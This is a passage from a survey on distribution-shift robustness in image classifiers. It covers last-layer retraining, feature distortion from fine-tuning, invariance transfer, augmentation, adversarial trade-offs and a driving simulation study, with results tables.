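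Yunis returned to the cars and trucks with a different training method. After each run, the method finds the three strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices and prevents the next network from using them. Over successive rounds, the networks began to rely on the cars and trucks. The range of features learned was therefore a limit in this case, and changing the training could widen that range without new images.

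A balanced retraining set identifies one unreliable attribute, so we should not expect it to help with an unrelated shift. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy improved on images with unfamiliar backgrounds but only slightly on ImageNet-R, even with all 45,000 retraining images, because renditions differ from photographs in more than their background. Retraining can even increase reliance on another attribute, as removing one of two spurious attributes did in the linear example.

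They also tried to reduce reliance on texture by adding copies of ImageNet pictures in different artistic styles to the training data. This allows a comparison between training only a new last layer and training the whole network on the same mixture.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New last layer, ImageNet and stylised copies | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
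| Full training, ImageNet and stylised copies | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

The new last layer gained 3.4 of the 3.8 points that full training gained on renditions, but only 0.9 of the 5.9 points on corruptions. The ordinary network already had most of the features for renditions that it could learn from the stylised images, but handling corruptions required changes to the features. This division depends on the model. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a new last layer helped on corruptions (ImageNet-C) but not on renditions (ImageNet-R).

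Retraining the last layer may be only a partial remedy, even for the attribute it targets. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* DFR improved performance on the worst groups, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

The same rich set of features can thus help under many shifts, even though the features a model should rely on vary from shift to shift. This would explain why general-purpose pretraining helps in many settings, yet DFR, which did best on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' comparison, did badly on NICO++. It also weakens the practical case for treating robustness as a single trait, because a model with every necessary feature can still fail until someone finds out which ones it should rely on.

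### Fine-tuning can damage good features

If rich features are a common cause of robustness, damaging them should lower accuracy on several shifts at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model: fine-tuning every layer, and fitting a linear probe to the frozen features. Across ten shifted tests, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and probing 66.2%, although fine-tuning did better in distribution (85.1% against 82.9%). These are the results for one CLIP model adapted to ImageNet:

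| Test | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |

A small example shows how the damage can occur. Suppose the correct output is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two properties of the input, and pretraining has supplied the feature a + b. In the fine-tuning data, b is always zero. A linear probe learns a weight of 2, which gives the right output for any a and b. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature, but only the coefficient of a, because b is zero in every example. If the last layer's weight starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the feature becomes 1.6a + b and the weight becomes 1.25. The output is then 2a + 1.25b, which is correct on the fine-tuning data but gives 3.25 instead of 4 when a and b are both 1.

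Fitting the last layer first avoids this problem. The weight is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error is left to correct and the feature doesn't change. In the experiments, this two-step method averaged 68.9% on the shifted tests and 85.7% in distribution, better than either method alone. Measurements of the features also weakly support the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images 13% further than those of shifted images. The two-step method moved both less than a tenth as far.

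The drops in accuracy on sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A are stronger evidence for the common-factor view than a correlation between models would be, because they result from changing one thing about the same pretrained model. But they do not settle the question, because fine-tuning changes every layer and could damage many separate invariances at once. ImageNet-V2 is an exception, since accuracy on it rose along with accuracy on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues expected this, because their theory predicts harm only when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good.

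*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar pattern, in which models pretrained on larger datasets show effective robustness during fine-tuning but lose it by the end. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports a more extreme case. After a model pretrained on LAION-2B was fine-tuned on ImageNet-V2, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 25.6% on ImageNet-R, from 51.1% to 21.1% on ObjectNet and from 63.0% to 24.5% on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 85.5% to 59.0%, so much of the decline was a general loss of competence.

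The newest example comes from models that predict the properties of molecules and materials from their atoms. In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026), fine-tuning a pretrained model beat training from scratch by 16.9% in distribution but only 9.7% out of distribution. Pretraining had mostly given different kinds of atom distinct representations, but these overlapped much more after fine-tuning. The gain could also be smaller out of distribution because the shifted data are harder to improve on.

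### Measuring richness without measuring robustness

Richness can't explain a model's robustness if we call the model rich because it does well under shift. Zhang and Bottou offer a definition that could avoid this circularity. One representation contains information that another lacks if adding the first to the second lowers the error of the best possible last layer. The result of this comparison depends on the data, and two networks that differ only in their random seed can be almost equivalent on ImageNet but differ a great deal on iNaturalist.

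An independent measure would therefore need a fixed set of properties, such as a bird's outline, posture and plumage, and ordinary photographs labelled for each. Researchers could count how many of these properties a linear probe can read from each model, then check whether the count predicts accuracy on several shifts among models with equal in-distribution accuracy. They could also refit every model's last layer on a few balanced examples from each shift, to separate the features a model has learned from the ones its original last layer uses. If the range of learned features is a general trait, the refitted models' scores should correlate across shifts even where the original scores do not.

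In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) measure a related property called manifold capacity. They randomly project a network's features for each class of image into fewer and fewer dimensions to find the smallest number that keeps the classes separable. The smaller that number, the higher the capacity. Capacity can be measured without shifted data, but "rich" in the paper means that training has reorganised the features around the task, which is different from having many features.

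*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether other measurable properties of a network predict its robustness. These included how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and how smoothly its predictions change as one image turns into another. No property was consistently the best predictor. Sensitivity to small changes explained 75% of the variance in accuracy on pixelated images among networks made smaller by one pruning method, but 11% among those made smaller by another. This is evidence against several simple candidates for a common factor, but it doesn't test richness itself, because none of the properties measures how many features a network has learned.

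Individual invariances are easier to measure. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted photographs of 61 objects onto natural backgrounds and applied up to 18 types of change, such as rotation, blur and altered colour. They measured the distance between a network's features for two images that differ only in the change applied, relative to the distance for two random images. A value near zero means the features are nearly invariant to that change.

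They then trained pairs of networks on the same objects, one with the three types of change that a later task would contain and the other with three different types. They froze the features and fitted a new last layer to recognise 30 new objects. Having the right invariances mattered as much as, and often more than, the number of training images, the design of the network or the choice of training classes. The wrong invariances could do harm, since a network that ignores colour is no help with a task that depends on it. These results support the view that robustness consists of separate invariances, although the experiment used distinct artificial changes, which made separate invariances more likely to appear. In most cases, the invariances also carried over well to unfamiliar objects, so a network can learn to ignore rotation in general without learning to ignore blur.

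## Experiments that train against one shift and test on others

A network can learn to ignore rotation without learning to ignore blur, but training on blurred pictures might still help it with noisy or foggy ones. To test this, researchers train two copies of a network, apply one kind of change, such as blur, to only one copy's training pictures, and test both copies on that change and several others. The copies have the same design and source photographs, so the differences between model families that complicate factor analyses can't explain the result.

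Training against one shift and testing on others tests the separate-invariances view more directly than any comparison of finished models, because it shows whether a gain on the trained shift extends to the others. Sometimes scores on the other shifts fall. A single trait cannot explain this on its own, because strengthening a trait that helps on every test should not lower any score.

### Networks trained on one distortion

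Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several image distortions, using ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. Compared with training on ordinary colour pictures, training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on other distortions in a few cases and lowered it in some.

The most surprising result was that a network trained on either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on the other, which is about 6% with 16 classes. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, but people would probably call both "grainy". Uniform noise seemed to be one of the hardest distortions for every network, so a small amount of transfer may not show up in these scores. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent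 Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) tests each of the same specialised networks on all the distortions and includes about 83,000 trials with human observers.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe a more orderly pattern on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training each made networks more robust to every type of noise and many types of blur, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast.

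Their explanation depends on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky fading towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine detail. This also helps with blur, which removes fine detail. But the network now relies more on low frequencies, which fog and reduced contrast disturb.

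This grouping has an advantage over most families of shifts because researchers can measure a corruption's frequencies before they test any network on it. It also predicts that noise and blur belong together, which is not obvious from the pictures because noise adds detail and blur removes it. But it does not explain the 2018 result. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise both change each pixel independently, so they spread their energy evenly over all frequencies, and training on one should have helped with the other. The two experiments used different images and noise strengths, which may explain the disagreement.

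Low-frequency corruptions do not form a family in which training against one protects against the others. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that Yin and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random changes to their low frequencies. The networks did not become more robust to low-frequency corruptions, and their accuracy on fog fell. Natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, so the random changes destroy much of what makes a picture look natural. A network can learn to do without fine detail, though its accuracy on clean pictures drops considerably, but it has little left to use if it must also ignore gradual changes in brightness across the picture.

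### Measuring the overlap between corruptions

Researchers can also group corruptions by the results of training. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) say that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when training on each corruption gives more protection against the other.

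Here is a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose training on motion blur raises accuracy by 20 points on motion blur and 12 on defocus blur, and training on defocus blur raises it by 24 points on defocus blur and 10 on motion blur. Each kind of training then gives half the benefit of direct training on the other blur (12/24 and 10/20), so the overlap is 0.5. One drawback is that the score cannot go below zero, so noise and fog would score 0 whether training on one made networks worse on the other or had no effect.

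Overlap also affects benchmark averages. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) warns that a benchmark gives too much weight to some kinds of corruption when some of its corruptions overlap with the rest much more than others do. For example, seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of noise or blur. If training on noise gained 5 points on each of those seven, lost 5 on both fog and contrast, and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 1.7 points. The network would look more robust in general despite doing worse in fog.

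### Eighteen invariances, one at a time

Speicher and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment of this kind in 2024. They trained a separate network for each of their 18 types of change and measured how sensitive its features were to all 18. Sensitivity is on the same scale as before, where a value near zero means that the features are nearly invariant to the change. These are the averages for networks trained on photographs of objects:

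| Pictures in the test | The change used in training | The other 17 changes | Networks trained without changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On the objects used in training, training cut sensitivity to the chosen change by almost two-thirds but left average sensitivity to the other changes the same. The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects and partly to ordinary photographs. Networks trained only on random patterns of pixels also became less sensitive to their training change on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their sensitivity was 0.39, compared with 0.50 for networks trained on unchanged patterns. The networks therefore learned an invariance that was fairly general across content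 but specific to one type of change, as the separate-invariances view predicts.

On the CIFAR photographs, networks trained on one change were slightly more sensitive to a different change than networks trained on no change. This is probably noise, since three other network designs showed almost no difference.

A few cases of transfer are not visible in the averages. Training on rotation or shearing also made networks less sensitive to horizontal and vertical flips, but training on flips did not help with rotation or shearing. One reason may be that turning an object upside down looks the same as flipping it vertically if its left and right sides match. Training on hue changes helped with colour removal, and vice versa. In these cases transfer occurs within small families of related changes, and some of it runs in only one direction, a difference that a single overlap score would average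 away.

Another experiment used eight sets of changes, each adding one change to the previous set. Networks whose training included every change in a later task reached almost 100% accuracy on it. Accuracy fell quickly when training left out some of those changes, and it fell further as more were missing. Extra invariances did no harm unless they conflicted with the task. Speicher and colleagues suggest that pretraining on broad data works so well in practice because it may supply a large set of invariances that includes the ones a task needs. A model with such a set would look generally robust even if it had learned each invariance separately.

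### Broad augmentation

Engineers usually rely on augmentation, which adds modified copies of the training pictures, often with many kinds of change. They rarely train against a single distortion. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each picture through a network built to compress or sharpen images while randomly changing the network's weights and internal signals. The resulting pictures are strangely distorted, but their objects are still recognisable.

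The table gives ResNet-50's error rates with different augmentations. The first two columns are for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the last two for classifiers trained on North American shopfronts.

| Augmentation | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
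| Artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Together, DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points, nearly the sum of the 6.1 and 5.0 points they cut separately. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not improve, so better overall accuracy cannot explain the combined gain.

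The combination also did better on ImageNet-C than a model pretrained on about 1,000 times as many labelled images, although neither method used any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. It had the lowest error on real blurry photographs, and every method that helped with the artificial corruptions also helped with the real blur. This is evidence against grouping shifts by whether the images are natural or synthetic. The strictest form of the separate-invariances view also does not predict this transfer. But DeepAugment produces so many distortions that it may teach many invariances to texture changes at once.

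On French shopfronts, by contrast, error stayed between 55.4% and 59.3%. The gap between French and North American error hardly changed, from 29.5 points without augmentation to between 28.6 and 29.4 with it. The French buildings differ in architecture and shopfront design, which none of these augmentations imitates. The researchers could keep each version of the shopfront data for only 30 days, so they did not test the other kinds of method on it. The results therefore do not rule out a gain from, say, broader pretraining.

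Augmentation did little for two other shifts. It usually brought no substantial gain on ImageNet-A. On the clothing photographs, one method deleted random rectangles from the training pictures to imitate objects that hide part of a garment. This raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but it raised the score on ordinary test pictures almost as much, from 77.6 to 78.9. Training on artistic styles, which had nothing to do with hidden clothes, raised the first score more, to 43.2. So even training designed for one shift may help mainly by making a model better in general.

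Larger networks did about as well on renditions as the best single augmentations, with ResNet-152 reaching an error of 58.7%. They also did better on corruptions and real blur, but on the clothing shifts they improved no more than their gain in ordinary accuracy. None of the methods helped consistently on every dataset.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives a newer example of transfer to renditions. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the benchmark's generated images gave a gain of more than 10% on ImageNet-R. However, eight of the benchmark's 14 shifts are styles inspired by ImageNet-R, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, so this is mostly transfer from generated renditions to real ones. The benchmark also shows that a model's ranking can change within one shift. One vision transformer did better than its rivals on mildly painted pictures but worse on strongly painted ones.

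### Diversity shifts and correlation shifts

Frequency applies only to changes in pixels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, propose a division that covers other shifts too, based on features of the input that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as a new drawing style in the test. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. If p and q are the training and test distributions, z is a value of such a feature and y is a label, the amounts are

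diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values found in both

where the sum runs over the labels. Both amounts lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the pictures in each dataset have water in the background and half have land. In training, 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 95% of those on land are landbirds, while in the test each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds. The correlation shift is then 0.45 and the diversity shift is 0. If a fifth of the test pictures instead had a desert background that never occurred in training, this alone would add a diversity shift of 0.1.

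Ye and colleagues estimate these amounts for real datasets by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, then comparing the distributions of the features it has learned. Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one kind of shift. The ImageNet variants have both, and even ImageNet-V2, whose pictures look just like the originals, has a noticeable correlation shift.

They then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for distribution shift, using four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where it beat ordinary training by more than the standard error, and lost a point for each where it did worse by more than that.

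| Method | Diversity shift (four datasets) | Correlation shift (three datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ordinary training on both diversity and correlation shift. The accuracies behind the scores make this weaker evidence for two families of shifts than it seems. RSC averaged 71.1% on the diversity datasets, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training. On PACS, the standard error for ordinary training rounded to zero, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points was enough to earn a point. VREx and GroupDRO each earned their only point for correlation shift on coloured digits, where VREx gained 26 percentage points and GroupDRO less than 3. On the two more realistic datasets, neither method differed clearly from ordinary training.

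Across all 15 methods, the two scores correlate at about −0.1, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.4. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that some methods do better on both kinds of shift, but it's too small to rule out a moderate general advantage. It also provides little evidence about the effects of diverse data or richer features, because the training methods all use much the same data.

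### When one kind of robustness costs another

Training on noise made networks worse in fog, and similar conflicts arise with shortcuts, which are spurious attributes that a model uses in place of the features that matter. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that in Li and colleagues' Whac-A-Mole study (2023), making a model rely less on one shortcut made it rely more on others. The linear example in the section on causal theory predicts this result, since removing one attribute there doubled the weight on the other.

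Such a conflict can go unnoticed, because a test for the first shortcut will show only an improvement. The 2024 survey, which covers language models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt, lists how shortcuts affect each other as a question for future research. It adds that mitigation is harder when nobody knows which shortcuts a model uses. A team then can't train against them one by one and check each time that the model hasn't come to rely more on the others.

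In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that a trade-off between robustness to different types of adversarial perturbation must exist in a simple statistical setting. Adversarial changes to a picture are small, but "small" can be defined in several ways. One attack may change every pixel slightly, while another may change a few pixels a lot, as long as the total change stays within a limit. Others move or rotate the picture.

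An invented example shows how two of these can conflict. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a classifier can use one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. Each weak feature equals 0.2 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first attack can change every feature by up to 0.4, and the second can make changes totaling 2, divided among the features in any way.

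| Classifier | No attack | Small change to every feature | Large change to a few features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Sum of the weak features | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| Strong feature with a weight of 25, plus the weak features | 93% | 28% | 28% |

The first attack moves the sum of the weak features by 40, enough to reverse its sign in nearly every case, but it can't change the sign of the strong feature. The second attack reverses the strong feature and barely affects the sum. The best compromise among classifiers that add the two sources with a fixed weight, shown in the last row, does badly against both attacks.

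In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh similarly found that networks trained against several attacks were less robust to each one than networks trained against that attack alone. On MNIST, training against three attacks gave only 50% accuracy under attack. Part of the reason was gradient masking, in which a network learns to make the attacks used in training ineffective without becoming robust to better ones.

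These conflicts are evidence against the idea that training against any shift raises one general trait, but they do not show that good robustness to several shifts is impossible. In the invented example, if the strong feature had values of +5 and −5 instead of +1 and −1, neither attack could reverse it, and a classifier that used it alone would score 90% under both. The trade-off exists because the available features are weak or easy to change. The theorem also concerns an attacker who looks for the worst possible change, whereas fog and foreign architecture are not chosen to exploit a particular network.

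### Several shifts at once

In real use, several shifts often occur together. Suppose a model is right on 70% of pictures under one shift and 80% under another. If the two shifts cause mistakes independently, the model should be right on about 56% when both occur (0.7 × 0.8). A higher figure means that the mistakes overlap or that one shift partly cancels the other, and a lower one means that the shifts make each other worse.

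In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, training more than 100,000 models. They created shifts by choosing which pictures to include in training, using three cases defined by Wiles and colleagues: a property is tied to the label, some of its values are rare, or some of its values are absent. For example, a network learning to name shapes might see almost only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, which ties colour to shape. The same training pictures might also contain no purple backgrounds. In the test, every combination was equally common.

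Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average. Rare values and missing values did more damage together than separately. But a property correlated with the label was harder than both of those together, and adding rare or missing values to it barely lowered accuracy further.

The extra loss may be small because the harder shift dominates. A network that has learned to name shapes by their colour uses little else, so an unfamiliar background hardly matters. The result may also be partly a floor effect. With three shapes and three colours, a network that used only colour would be right on a third of the test pictures, no better than guessing, so a second shift could not lower its accuracy much further. In either case, the small extra loss does not show that the network is robust to the second shift.

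The other main finding is more favourable to the view that robustness is a general trait. A method that improved results under one shift tended to improve them under the others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple augmentation did best overall. These results are average accuracies for the main groups of methods, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. The researchers created the shifts in the controlled datasets, and the natural datasets contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

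| Method | Controlled, no pretraining | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, no pretraining | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Methods against spurious attributes | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Methods for rare groups | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Methods for unseen conditions | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

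Pretraining helped every method under every shift, and it raised the ordinary network's score on the controlled datasets by 19 points. Augmentation helped less consistently. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods scored below the ordinary network on the natural datasets, three of them by only about two points. Methods designed to counter spurious attributes helped on the controlled datasets without pretraining, but fell behind the ordinary network when pretraining was used.

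The gains on several shifts may also come partly from better classification in general, since all the augmentation methods raised accuracy even when there was no shift. Jeon and colleagues compared raw accuracy with that of the ordinary network. They did not report effective robustness, which would have separated gains in robustness from this general improvement.

### Changing driving conditions one by one

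Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, applied the same approach to driving. Their networks steer a simulated car from camera images. The researchers could vary five conditions: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car meets other cars or animals. They trained each network on a narrow set of conditions, then tested it with one, two or three conditions changed.

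On average, performance fell by 31.15% when the setting changed from country to city and by 31.00% when it changed from day to night. Moderate rain lowered it by about 7%. Changing to city and night together lowered it by 28.63%, slightly less than either change alone, but changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. These averages don't all cover the same networks. For instance, only a network trained in spring can be tested on a change from spring to summer, and the spring-trained network was the weakest of the three compared on equal amounts of data. The 81% loss may therefore be due as much to that network's weakness as to the combination of changes.

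Results for a single network avoid this problem. The table shows driving success rates, in percent, for a network that uses features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model. The first version was trained on dry summer days in the countryside, and the second was also trained on summer nights there.

| Test conditions (summer) | Trained on rural days | Trained on rural days and nights |
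|---|---|---|
| Country, day | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Country, night | 92.1 | Part of training |
| Country, night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| City, day | 60.6 | 70.1 |
| City, night | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| City, day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| City, day, rain, animals | 84.8 | 81.0 |

The first version scored 84.8% in the city at night, far better than in the city by day. If city and night caused unrelated failures, it should have scored about 56%. The researchers suggest that street lighting may bring out useful edges at night. Lighting would not explain why rain also made the city easier. The simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, so part of the difference may come from the recorded routes.

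Adding night drives to the training data raised the score for daytime city driving from 60.6% to 70.1%, although none of the added drives took place in a city or in daylight. If robustness had a common factor, we would expect this sort of gain on an untrained shift. But the scores for the rainy city fell slightly, and the score for country roads at night with animals fell by more than 5 points, even though the training data now included night drives. With about 100 simulated drives per condition, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

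The choice of features had a much larger and more consistent effect. A vision transformer trained from scratch succeeded in 63% of drives after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. With features from BLIP-2, a pretrained model, the figures were 89%, 88% and 90%. With features from two other pretrained models, CLIP and DINO, success was also at least 85% after three changes. Pretrained features came closer to helping with every shift than anything else Mallak and Maalouf varied. This supports a common cause in pretraining, but not necessarily a single trait, because large collections of web images contain plenty of cities, snow and night scenes. The benefit was also uneven. The BLIP-2 network averaged 88.5% across the changed conditions but only 60.6% on a dry summer day in the city.
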